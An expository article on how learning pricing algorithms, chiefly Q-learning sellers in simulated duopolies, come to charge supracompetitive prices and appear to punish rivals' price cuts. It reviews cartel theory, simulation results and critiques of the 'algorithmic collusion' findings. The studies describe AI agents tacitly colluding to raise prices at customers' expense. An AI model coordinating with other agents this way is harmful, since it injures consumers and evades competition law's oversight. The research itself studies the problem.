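# Cartels and market dominance among self-interested AI agents

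## What a cartel without an agreement is

A cartel is a group of competing sellers who restrict competition among themselves, usually by keeping prices high, holding back output or dividing up customers. Economists call this collusion. Collusion is explicit when it rests on an agreement, such as a price fixed at a meeting. It is tacit when it arises without communication or agreement, because each seller watches the others and finds that cutting its price would not be profitable. Competition law mostly pursues explicit collusion, which was workable for most of the law's history because people who want to fix prices generally have to talk.

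*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon's marketplace in 2015. By 2021 more than 130 companies specialised in pricing software. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, while others learn by trying prices, recording the profit and moving towards the more profitable ones.

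*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) starts from a hypothetical case in which two firms sell the same goods online. Each manager hands pricing to a learning program without knowing that the rival has done the same. Profits dip at first, but then prices climb and settle at a higher level. Both managers are pleased, though neither understands how the program arrived at that price.

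The story ends in a cartel-like outcome, meaning high prices, low output or a divided market like one a cartel would produce, regardless of what sustains it. Self-interested agents can also produce market dominance, where one agent takes a lasting, disproportionate share of sales or profit, or controls the terms on which the others trade. Dominance requires no coordination, but customers can end up paying as much as they would under a cartel.

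### Competition on price and on quantity

The usual benchmark for calling a price high is the competitive price, also called the Nash price, at which no seller can earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. Any price above it is supracompetitive. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the sellers would set to maximise their joint profit.

The competitive price depends on how sellers compete. In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices and customers decide where to buy. If two sellers offer identical goods at the same constant cost, the competitive price equals that cost, because at any higher shared price either seller could undercut the other by a cent and take the whole market. Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, remark that this seems to contradict observation, since prices in markets with few sellers do not typically equal cost.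 Differences between the goods explain part of the gap. If the goods differ somewhat, some customers stay with a more expensive seller, and the competitive price is above cost even without collusion.

In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities and the price is whatever clears the market, so collusion shows up as reduced output. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price equals 1 minus their total output. A monopolist would produce 1/2, so two colluding sellers would make 1/4 each, sell at 1/2 and earn 1/8 each. But a seller whose rival makes 1/4 earns the most by making 3/8. Neither seller can gain by changing its output alone only when both make 1/3, which lowers the price to 1/3 and each seller's profit to 1/9.

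### One market in numbers

Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses a single small market, which Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calls the workhorse environment of the literature. Two sellers with slightly different products set prices at the same moment, over and over. Demand follows the logit formula, in which each customer buys from one seller, from the other, or not at all. Seller 1's share of customers is

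q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Differentiation is measured by μ, and when it is smaller, customers switch more readily over a small price gap. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its share of customers, (p₁ − c) × q₁, where c is the cost of a unit. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which established this market as the standard one, set a to 2, c to 1, μ to 0.25 and a₀ to 0.

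A seller considering a small price rise weighs the extra margin on the customers who stay against the margin lost on those who leave. The two balance when p − c = μ/(1 − q). If both sellers charge the same price, this gives a price of about 1.47, and each serves 47% of customers. A single owner of both products would charge more, because it keeps the customers who switch from one product to the other. Its condition is p − c = μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a price of about 1.93.

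| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of customers | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| Best one-period cut from the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62% | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit by half. Customers pay more, and the share who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%. But if both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, either can cut its price to 1.662 and earn 0.4117 for that period, as the last row shows, while the other earns less than its competitive profit. Such a departure from the prevailing pattern is called a deviation. If the market opened only once, both sellers would have reason to deviate, so they could not sustain the monopoly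 price.

### Why a threat can hold a price up

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed how self-interest alone can sustain collusion when the same firms compete repeatedly. Each firm charges the high price until somebody undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later profit. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit next period. A seller that stays at the monopoly price earns 0.3375 in every period, worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 ever after. Staying is at least as good when

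0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

So the threat deters a price cut if a seller values profit next period at more than about 39% of the same profit today. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40% and ran their main simulations at 95%. At 95%, a cut gains the seller 0.074 now but loses it future profit worth about 2.18. A seller then does best for itself by keeping its price high, so it needs neither a contract nor goodwill towards its rival.

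The threat must also be one that the sellers would carry out. Here they would, because once competitive pricing begins, each seller's best reply is to price competitively too. In this market, a penalty of one period at the competitive price, followed by a return to the monopoly price, is enough to deter a price cut if δ exceeds about 0.65.

The threshold varies with the market. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a chapter from a game theory course, shows that δ must be at least 1/2 for two sellers of identical goods. For the two-seller Cournot market above, the same reasoning gives 9/17, or about 0.53. With ten sellers it gives 0.75, and the figure approaches 1 as the number of sellers grows, because each member's share of the cartel profit shrinks and the gain from overproducing grows relative to that share.

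Harsher penalties let less patient sellers collude. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, found that the most effective symmetric punishments are stick-and-carrot schemes, in which everyone earns very low profit for a short time and then returns to collusion. If both sellers in the Cournot market respond to a deviation by flooding the market for one period, driving the price to zero, the threshold falls from 9/17 to 1/8. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so the bad period must start again if anyone fails to take part. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalized this to strategies that specify a path of play, a punishment for leaving it, and a punishment for leaving the punishment.

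In all these schemes the sellers see exactly what their rivals did, and if the threat of punishment is strong enough, no one cheats. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, saw that this makes collusion hard to study in real markets, because punishments that never happen don't appear in the data. They analysed firms that choose quantities and observe only the market price, which also moves with random swings in demand. The firms restrict output while the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they all switch to Cournot output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

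In this model, weak demand sets off price wars even though no firm has cheated. Every firm knows that the others kept to the plan, but joining the price war is still rational, because if firms ignored low prices, each would have reason to overproduce. Observers therefore can't reliably infer from a price war that a cartel has failed, or from steady high prices that a threat of punishment sustains them.

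### Sellers that learn

The firms in these theories know the demand curve and can work out the consequences of a plan. A learning agent can do neither at first. It sets a price, sees its profit, adjusts its estimates and sets another price. Its policy is the rule it learns for turning what it observes into a price. Many of the simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how much each action has been worth in each situation.

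Such an agent has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn their value. It commonly picks a random price some fraction of the time and the best-looking price otherwise, often with the random fraction shrinking towards zero. Exploration costs money, but a seller usually learns only the profit from the price it actually charged, so without exploring it may never discover that a price cut would be lucrative.

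Q-learning is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to reach the best policy when a single agent faces a stable environment. A rival that is also learning is part of the environment and keeps changing, so the guarantee no longer holds, as Calvano and colleagues note. If two such sellers settle on policies, those policies may not be good replies to each other, so researchers have to check afterwards.

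Regret is one way to grade a learner. Bichler and colleagues define it as the profit that the best single fixed action would have earned over the whole history, minus the profit that the agent did earn:

Regret(T) = maxₓ Σₜ uₜ(x) − Σₜ uₜ(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the action in period t, and uₜ(x) is what action x would have earned in that period. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per period shrinks to zero. Regret is calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation that a different price would have provoked. For example, two sellers who charged the monopoly price of 1.925 for a thousand periods would each have a regret of about 74, or 0.0742 per period, because a constant price of 1.662 would have earned more against the rival's actual prices. But if the rival would have retaliated against the lower price, neither seller made a mistake by charging 1.925.

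### How collusive, and by whose definition

Researchers compare results across markets using a collusion index, on which 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome. Calvano and colleagues calculate it from profits, as average profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) does the same, while *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses prices instead of profits.

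The price and profit indices can give quite different numbers for the same behaviour, even when two studies observe identical prices, because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. If both sellers in the logit market charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.5 and the profit index about 0.71. A price index of 0.67 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.87. The bottom of the scale is also slightly imprecise, because simulated sellers usually choose from a short list of prices that may not include the exact competitive one. Calvano and colleagues calculate that settling on the next price up already yields a profit index of about 0.12.

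Researchers disagree about whether the word "collusion" should depend on why prices are high, which no index shows. Harrington holds that it must, and defines collusion as the use of strategies that contain a reward–punishment scheme. Rivals later treat a firm favourably if it keeps to the supracompetitive outcome and unfavourably if it departs from it. Harrington compares this to a self-enforcing contract with a penalty that is credible and heavy enough to deter. The argument for this narrow definition is that prices can be high for other reasons. For example, firms might lobby a government for a price floor and then charge well above the competitive level without any such scheme.

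A broader definition depends only on the outcome. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024) define algorithmic collusion as any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to do so. Harrington also wrote the narrower definition. The argument for the broader one is that customers pay the same whether or not a threat sustains the price.

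A definition based on outcomes suits measuring harm, while one based on mechanism is better for predicting whether the harm will last. If prices are high because the programs learned poorly, a better program could profit by undercutting them, but a working threat of retaliation would deter the better program too. Calvano and colleagues similarly argue that firms would probably soon discard software that grossly fails to optimise. Here "enforced collusion" means Harrington's narrow sense, a cartel-like outcome that lasts because rivals respond to a price cut in a way that makes cutting unprofitable.

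### Three causes of high prices

In the theory of cartels, the threat of punishment keeps prices high. If that threat is at work, a seller that knew its rival's policy in full and calculated its best response, the plan that earns it the most against that policy, would leave its price unchanged. This is a demanding condition. A rival may respond to a price cut by lowering its own price, but this deters the cut only if the seller loses more from the response than it gained from the cut. The punishment must also be enough to deter even the most profitable deviation available.

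High prices can also persist simply because the sellers' programs have not learned that undercutting would be their best response. The programs may have a wrong model of the market. Conjeaud and colleagues point to a long line of work on sellers that estimate demand as if they had no competitor and end up charging too much. The programs may also learn too slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) traces high prices to "spontaneous coupling", a statistical link between algorithms that are slow to learn the value of the competitive action, which makes joint collusion look more attractive.

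An early simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) shows why the distinction matters. Its Q-learning sellers competed on quantity and held output below the Cournot level. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but Calvano and colleagues observe that output fell even further when the programs had no memory and no concern for future profit. Without memory, a seller cannot punish a rival, and it has no reason to fear punishment if it ignores future profit.

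The remaining cause is an advantage in commitment or speed. Suppose that in the logit market one seller fixes its price for a long stretch while the other can reprice at once. The slow seller does best by charging about 1.64, knowing that the fast one will then charge about 1.55. Both prices exceed the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast one 0.295, compared with 0.223 under ordinary competition. Neither has overlooked a better price, and the fast seller's reply is not a punishment, since it would choose the same price if the market were closing the next day. The fast seller also gets most of the extra profit, so this kind of advantage can lead towards dominance as well as high prices.

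Hansen, Misra and Pai describe work by Brown and MacKay in which prices can depart from the Nash level when firms know the true demand but update their prices at different times. Salcedo studied firms that commit to an algorithm instead of a price, and argued that optimised algorithms will inevitably reach a collusive outcome. Calvano and colleagues object that this depends on each algorithm being able to decode the others from time to time while the others stay unchanged. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law-review article, concludes that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can trigger higher prices in a market where no firms collude.

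## Q-learning sellers in a simulated duopoly

Waltman and Kaymak's simulation did not show whether its sellers restricted output because overproducing would have cost them money or because they had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations when sellers set prices. They placed two Q-learning sellers in the logit market, let them compete until their behaviour settled, and then examined the policies the sellers had learned. The sellers started with no knowledge of demand and could not communicate.

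Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is popular among computer scientists and has only a few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, see little evidence that it is widespread in pricing, so Calvano and colleagues' experiment is best read as a test of what a simple learning algorithm can do.

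### How the table changes

In a Q-learning seller's table, each row stands for a situation, called a state, and each column for a price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then pricing as well as possible from the next period on. After each period the seller corrects a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

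new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, and s′ is the state it has moved into. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the new state's row, and represents what the seller expects to earn from there on. The discount factor δ converts this into today's value. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The main experiment uses α = 0.15, so the old estimate keeps 85% of the weight.

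For example, suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. If they stayed there forever, each would earn 0.322 per period, worth about 6.45 in total when δ is 0.95. Suppose that one seller's table has the correct value of 6.45 for staying but an overly optimistic 6.60 for cutting to 1.62. The seller cuts, and because its rival is still at 1.78, it earns 0.354. It is now in a new state, where its own last price was 1.62 and its rival's was 1.78. Let the best entry for that state be 6.20, which is lower because the rival tends to respond to a cut with a low price. The update is then

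0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.55

The cut raised profit in that period, but the table entry for the cut fell. After four such updates, with the rest of the table unchanged, the entry would be 6.43, and the seller would go back to charging 1.78. The formula has no term for punishment. If a rival's reactions make price cuts costly, the loss enters the table through the value of the next state.

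### The set-up

Each seller chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 table entries. Each entry started at the value that would be correct if the rival always priced at random.

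In period t, a seller picked a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise the price with the highest entry. The main experiment set β to 4 × 10⁻⁶, so about 67% of choices were still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Through random choices alone, a seller would visit each entry about 20 times. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with these settings, which lasted more than 1.5 million periods on average, according to their online appendix. They also repeated the experiment for 10,000 combinations of α and β.

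### Where prices settled

The average profit index was 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.70 and 0.90 across all combinations of learning settings. Prices were usually well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. The sellers were identical at the start, but they charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on two different constant prices, and in the rest prices cycled, mostly between two values.

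Calvano and colleagues then calculated each seller's best response to its rival's final policy. In about half the sessions, both sellers were playing a best response in every state that occurred, which economists call an equilibrium on the path of play. Across the main experiment, sellers lost an average of only 0.2% of profit by not playing a best response on that path. The profit index was also 0.85 in the equilibrium sessions, so the average did not depend on the sellers that made mistakes. The policies were worse in states that did not normally occur, and they almost never formed an equilibrium across all states.

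As another check, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that punishment needs. The profit index fell to 0.16 when they lowered δ to 0.35, just below the level at which a threat could sustain the monopoly price, and to 0.185 when they removed the sellers' memory. Both figures are close to the 0.12 that the coarse list of prices can produce without collusion. The researchers conclude that the programs can learn to compete when competing is the only rational choice, so their high prices elsewhere must come from more sophisticated strategies.

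This is reasonable evidence, though removing a seller's memory changes more than its ability to punish. A seller without memory has only 15 entries to learn, and its sessions settled in about 5,000 periods. Among impatient sellers, the profit index rose slightly as δ fell below 0.35, contrary to the theory of cartels. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of the update formula, in which a lower δ also gives new profits more weight relative to old ones and can disrupt learning.

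### The forced price cut

The most influential part of the study is a test of what happens after one seller cuts its price. Calvano and colleagues froze the learned policies, waited for prices to settle, and forced one seller to charge a lower price for a single period. After that, both sellers followed their learned policies. The following sequence starts from 1.78, the most common price on which both sellers settled.

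Each seller earns 0.322 per period before the price cut. In period 1 the experimenters lower one seller's price to 1.62, the most profitable one-period cut on the list. That seller's profit rises to 0.354, while the profit of its rival, still charging 1.78, falls to 0.238.

In period 2 the rival responds to the cut by lowering its own price by 13% on average, to about 1.54. The first seller could now raise its price again, but it lowers it further, to about 1.56. At those prices it earns about 0.25, which is about 0.07 less than if it had never cut. That loss is more than twice the 0.03 it gained the period before.

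Both prices rise from period 3 and, on average, return to their old level about six periods after the cut. The forced cut reduces the first seller's discounted profit by about 3% over the whole episode.

The pattern was similar for other starting prices and other sizes of price cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The appendix reports a rate of 93.6% across all 1,000 sessions, including those with price cycles.

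### Why it looks like punishment

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a reward–punishment scheme that the programs found by trial and error. Friedman's trigger strategy never appeared in their sessions. They explain that sellers that explore will eventually cut their prices by accident, which under a trigger strategy would start a permanent price war. The learned behaviour is closer to Abreu's stick-and-carrot schemes, although the price war is milder than it could be and the recovery is gradual.

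When the experimenters cut one seller's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival dropped to about 1.54 and the first seller fell to about 1.55 before both prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting, and argue that it makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a mechanical return to a resting point. If prices simply drifted back after any disturbance, one would expect a small cut to cause only a small deviation. This is their main argument against that more mundane explanation.

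They also point to the first seller's behaviour in period 2. Its rival's last observed price was still high, so it had no obvious reason to go lower unless its table already reflected the coming price war. Across learning settings, the size of the rival's price cut had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit index.

The overshooting argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The program learns each entry in its lookup table separately, and the update formula ignores how close two prices are, such as 1.74 and 1.78, so even a purely mechanical return could follow an uneven path. Calvano and colleagues also found that in 92% of sessions prices returned to the same resting point from all 225 states, whatever had moved them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the drop and recovery but dispute that it shows deterrence.

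### More sellers and less stable markets

Calvano and colleagues varied the market in many ways. The table, drawn from their text and appendix, shows the profit index and the share of sessions in which the forced price cut lost money.

| Market | Profit index | Forced cut lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, main experiment | 0.85 | 94% |
| Three sellers | 0.64 | 88% |
| Four sellers | 0.56 | 90% |
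| Two sellers of identical products | 0.77 | 88% |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 | 84% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 | 99% |
| Memory of two periods instead of one | 0.57 | 44% |
| A third seller that enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | 43% |

The decline with more sellers fits cartel theory, but part of it occurs because learning becomes harder. With three sellers the table grows to about 50,000 entries, and with four to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore and lowered the learning rate, the profit index rose from 0.64 to 0.75. They also cite a review of laboratory experiments in which human sellers often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, though some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups.

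In the last two rows, profit was still more than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level, but in over half the sessions a seller would have gained from the forced price cut. Punishment can't explain the high prices in those sessions, because it didn't make the cut unprofitable. Economists cite this experiment most often as evidence of enforced collusion, yet some versions of its market produced high prices without effective enforcement.

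Cost differences lowered the profit index less than economists might have expected. When Calvano and colleagues kept one seller's unit cost at 1 and reduced the other's to 0.25, the index fell only to 0.71. Under ordinary competition, those costs would give the low-cost seller 72% of the two sellers' combined sales. Collusion reduced that seller's advantage, since the high-cost seller's proportional gain over its competitive profit was 1.44 times its rival's.

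### The speed of learning

A session lasts 1.5 million periods, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the objection that learning would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Frick compares this with German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million periods would last 114 years.

Q-learning is slow partly because it changes one entry at a time. But Frick calculates that sellers pricing at random could visit all 3,375 entries 20 times each in 67,500 periods, far fewer than the sessions took. The rest of the delay comes from having two learners. A rival that prices at random does not punish price cuts, so there is no collusion to learn. Until its rival has largely stopped experimenting, a seller cannot discover that the rival reacts to price cuts.

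Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, take the objection further. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Both firms would have to commit to the same algorithm and start it at the same moment with the same settings and list of prices. They argue that such close coordination would itself suggest an explicit cartel. The requirement of identical settings looks too strong, since the profit index stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 when Calvano and colleagues gave the two sellers different learning rates or amounts of exploration. But both sellers still ran Q-learning with the same 15 prices, so the rest of the objection stands.

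Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before a session ends, so customers could pay more long before the policies are final. They add that financial markets can see millions of interactions within days or even hours, although their model would need substantial changes to apply there. They also expected algorithms that generalise from one price to nearby prices to learn faster.

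Frick tested that last idea with soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. Pairs of these sellers could reach a collusive outcome in about 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price per hour. But their average profit index was only about 0.30, and only 36% of the forced price cuts that Frick tested were unprofitable. The profitable cuts gained the seller at most about 1%. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, raised the index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, but its sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did. The speed objection is therefore much weaker against high prices in general than against enforced collusion.

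### Trained sellers with new partners

Firms might avoid the long learning period by training their software in a simulation before using it. This works well for board games, because a good move is good against almost any opponent. But pricing depends on coordinating with a particular rival, and different pairs may coordinate in different ways, so what the software learns in simulation may not carry over to the market.

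Calvano and colleagues tested how much of what sellers learn carries over to new partners. They paired sellers that had finished learning in different sessions and let them continue to learn with random exploration switched off. The profit index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a slightly lower index than before. With exploration switched back on, the index returned to 0.84.

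Calvano and colleagues conclude that training in advance may not be completely useless. The initial collapse matters more to a firm thinking of buying such software, because it suggests the program would start out pricing close to competitively against an unfamiliar rival. Recovery still took tens of thousands of periods. At one price per hour, that is more than a year of learning at the firm's expense.

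### Sellers that move in turn

In all these sessions, both sellers set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, instead used Maskin and Tirole's model, in which two sellers take turns and each price lasts two periods. Klein argues that competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same time. Calvano and colleagues object that a two-period commitment is questionable because software can change prices very quickly, and that the commitment itself may make coordination easier.

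Klein's sellers offer identical products at no cost, and the cheaper one serves the whole market. Each chooses from seven prices between 0 and 1 and looks only at its rival's current price, which leaves a table of just 49 entries. Because a price lasts two periods, the update adds the profit from the first period, the discounted profit after the rival has moved, and the best value available at the seller's next turn:

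new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π₁ + δπ₂ + δ² × max Q(s′, a′)]

After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, in which both sellers earned more than the competitive benchmark and neither could gain by changing its policy. In 241 of these runs, the sellers had reached the monopoly price. Klein then forced one seller in each of the 241 runs to cut its price, which set off a downward price spiral that made the cut unprofitable. Prices in each run stayed low for several periods and then jumped straight back to the monopoly level. Because the jumps came at different times, the average price across runs rose gradually.

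The equilibria nearly disappeared when Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven. Most runs now ended in repeating cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles and often observe them in petrol markets. Average profit stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the sellers earned unequal amounts. The same seller always made the costly jump, while the other kept undercutting and earned about as much as it would have under a perfect cartel, or more. The seller that earned less was generally not playing a best response, so it could have done better with a different policy.

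## Whether the Q-learning sellers really punish price cuts

The main evidence that Q-learning sellers punish price cuts is that after a forced cut, the rival lowers its price too, the seller that made the cut loses money, and both prices recover. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined whether something other than punishment could produce this pattern. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, then froze the policies so no seller learned or explored during the tests.

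The original findings held up, with an average price index of 0.67. When the experimenters forced one seller to make the most profitable one-period price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both prices returned to their old pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. The drop and recovery therefore don't depend on one team's code, and the dispute is about how to interpret them.

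### Price rises also trigger price wars

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a price cut. A seller whose policy served only to deter undercutting would not need to start a price war when its rival raised its price.

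Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already reported price wars after price rises. They also found that sellers can settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punish departures from them. They accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, but question how closely it resembles human collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that Friedman's grim trigger strategy also punishes price rises, since any departure from the agreed price ends cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this. A price war after a price rise therefore doesn't rule out punishment, though Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that programs learning by trial and error would come to respond this way.

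The behaviour may depend on what the sellers can observe. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Each seller received a summary of whether its rival had recently been raising or cutting its price. These sellers reached a price index of about 0.38. When the experimenter raised one seller's price by two steps for five periods, the other raised its own by about 0.10. After a two-step cut, the other lowered its price by about 0.06. One would expect these responses from a cartel, but the design made them easy to learn, because the sellers chose among six moves such as "match the rival" and "follow it upward".

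### Why every path leads back

Once two sellers' policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the prices from all 225 starting points for each of 1,024 pairs of sellers. In 914 of these, prices settled into the same pattern from every starting point, which is why they recover after a price cut.

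Prices can recover after a cut even when the sellers have learned nothing. Sellers with random numbers in their Q-tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained sellers. Trained sellers also returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14, and usually settled at higher prices.

A return from everywhere can't show that sellers punish price cuts, but it can't show that they don't. A smaller market makes this clear. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, let each seller choose only between the competitive price and the monopoly price. With one period of memory this leaves 256 possible pairs of policies, few enough to check them all. Only three policies can form an equilibrium, in each case when both sellers use the same one:

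| Policy of both sellers | After both charged the high price | After only one did | After both charged the low price | Always returns to high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Grim trigger | High | Low | Low | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | High | Low | High | Yes |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, both sellers respond to a price cut by charging the low price for one period, then return to the high price. In this market, that punishment deters cuts if the discount factor δ is above about 0.27. The sellers return to high prices from every starting point.

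Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also construct a pair of policies, for sellers A and B, that behaves in the same way after a cut but is not an equilibrium. If A undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The cut costs A money, so a researcher who tested only A's cut would report a punishment scheme. But if B undercuts, A keeps charging the high price, so B could undercut forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338, about 9% more. In this pair, too, every starting point leads back to high prices, even though nothing deters B from cutting.

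### Frozen sellers with new partners

A seller that had learned a general method of punishing price cuts might be able to use it on a new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs 2,000 times, with learning turned off, and averaged the results over all starting points. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It still fell to 0.14 even when the sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. In a similar test by Calvano and colleagues, the sellers kept learning after switching rivals, which made it harder to tell what they had learned before the switch.

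Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran an earlier frozen test with 20 possible prices and found competitive pricing on average. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each policy suits the rival it trained with. They show two pairs of sellers that settled on the same high price but had quite different price wars after the same cut. When the sellers could learn again, fairly high profits returned, but only after a long time.

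Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each seller with a rival scripted to play grim trigger, starting from a cooperative price. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut this rival within four periods and never got cooperation back. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, so the form of the table did not cause this failure.

These results are good evidence that the sellers didn't learn a strategy for keeping prices high that works with new rivals, but weaker evidence about how the original pairs behaved. A frozen seller that has never met a grim-trigger rival has had no chance to learn what undercutting one costs. Strategies that do punish price cuts can also fail to keep prices high against an unfamiliar rival. If a win-stay, lose-shift seller meets a grim-trigger seller in the two-price market, they keep the high price only if both start there.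 From any other start they never both charge it, although each policy is an equilibrium when both sellers use it.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices survived a change of rival in one case, where each seller could observe only its own last price. At some cost levels, these sellers still earned profits well above the competitive level, and a new rival made almost no difference. Sellers that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot punish it, so the threat of punishment could not have sustained the high prices that carried over best.

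### One price cut or a whole plan

Punishment has to make undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced one-period price cut lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92%. On average, it gained the seller 0.035 in the first period and cost it 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues, though other results from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso seem at first to contradict it.

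They then calculated the most profitable plan available to each seller. With the rival's policy frozen, the seller faces a fixed problem with 225 states, which dynamic programming can solve exactly. The solution gives the best price in every state, accounting for all of the rival's later responses. Following it would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair consisted of two such sellers.

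The two tests give the seller different amounts of freedom. In the forced cut, the experimenters change one price, and from the next period the seller follows its learned policy, which leads it into the price war. Under the best plan, the seller also chooses every later price, so it can respond differently to the rival's low price or reach a state where the rival's table happens to prescribe a very high one. A seller whose rival always charged 1.78 could gain only about 10% by charging 1.62 in every period. The average gain of 17.5% therefore suggests that many of the best plans do more than undercut, probably by exploiting parts of the rival's table that training had barely reached.

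The other figure to reconcile is the estimate by Calvano and colleagues that sellers gave up only 0.2% of profit by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that calculation as changing one price at a time, with the seller's own policy setting all later prices. By a standard result in game theory, if no such change raised profit in any of the 225 states, a longer plan could not raise it either. But the 0.2% covers only the states that occurred in normal play. Calvano and colleagues reported much worse policies in the other states, and a profitable plan can pass through those.

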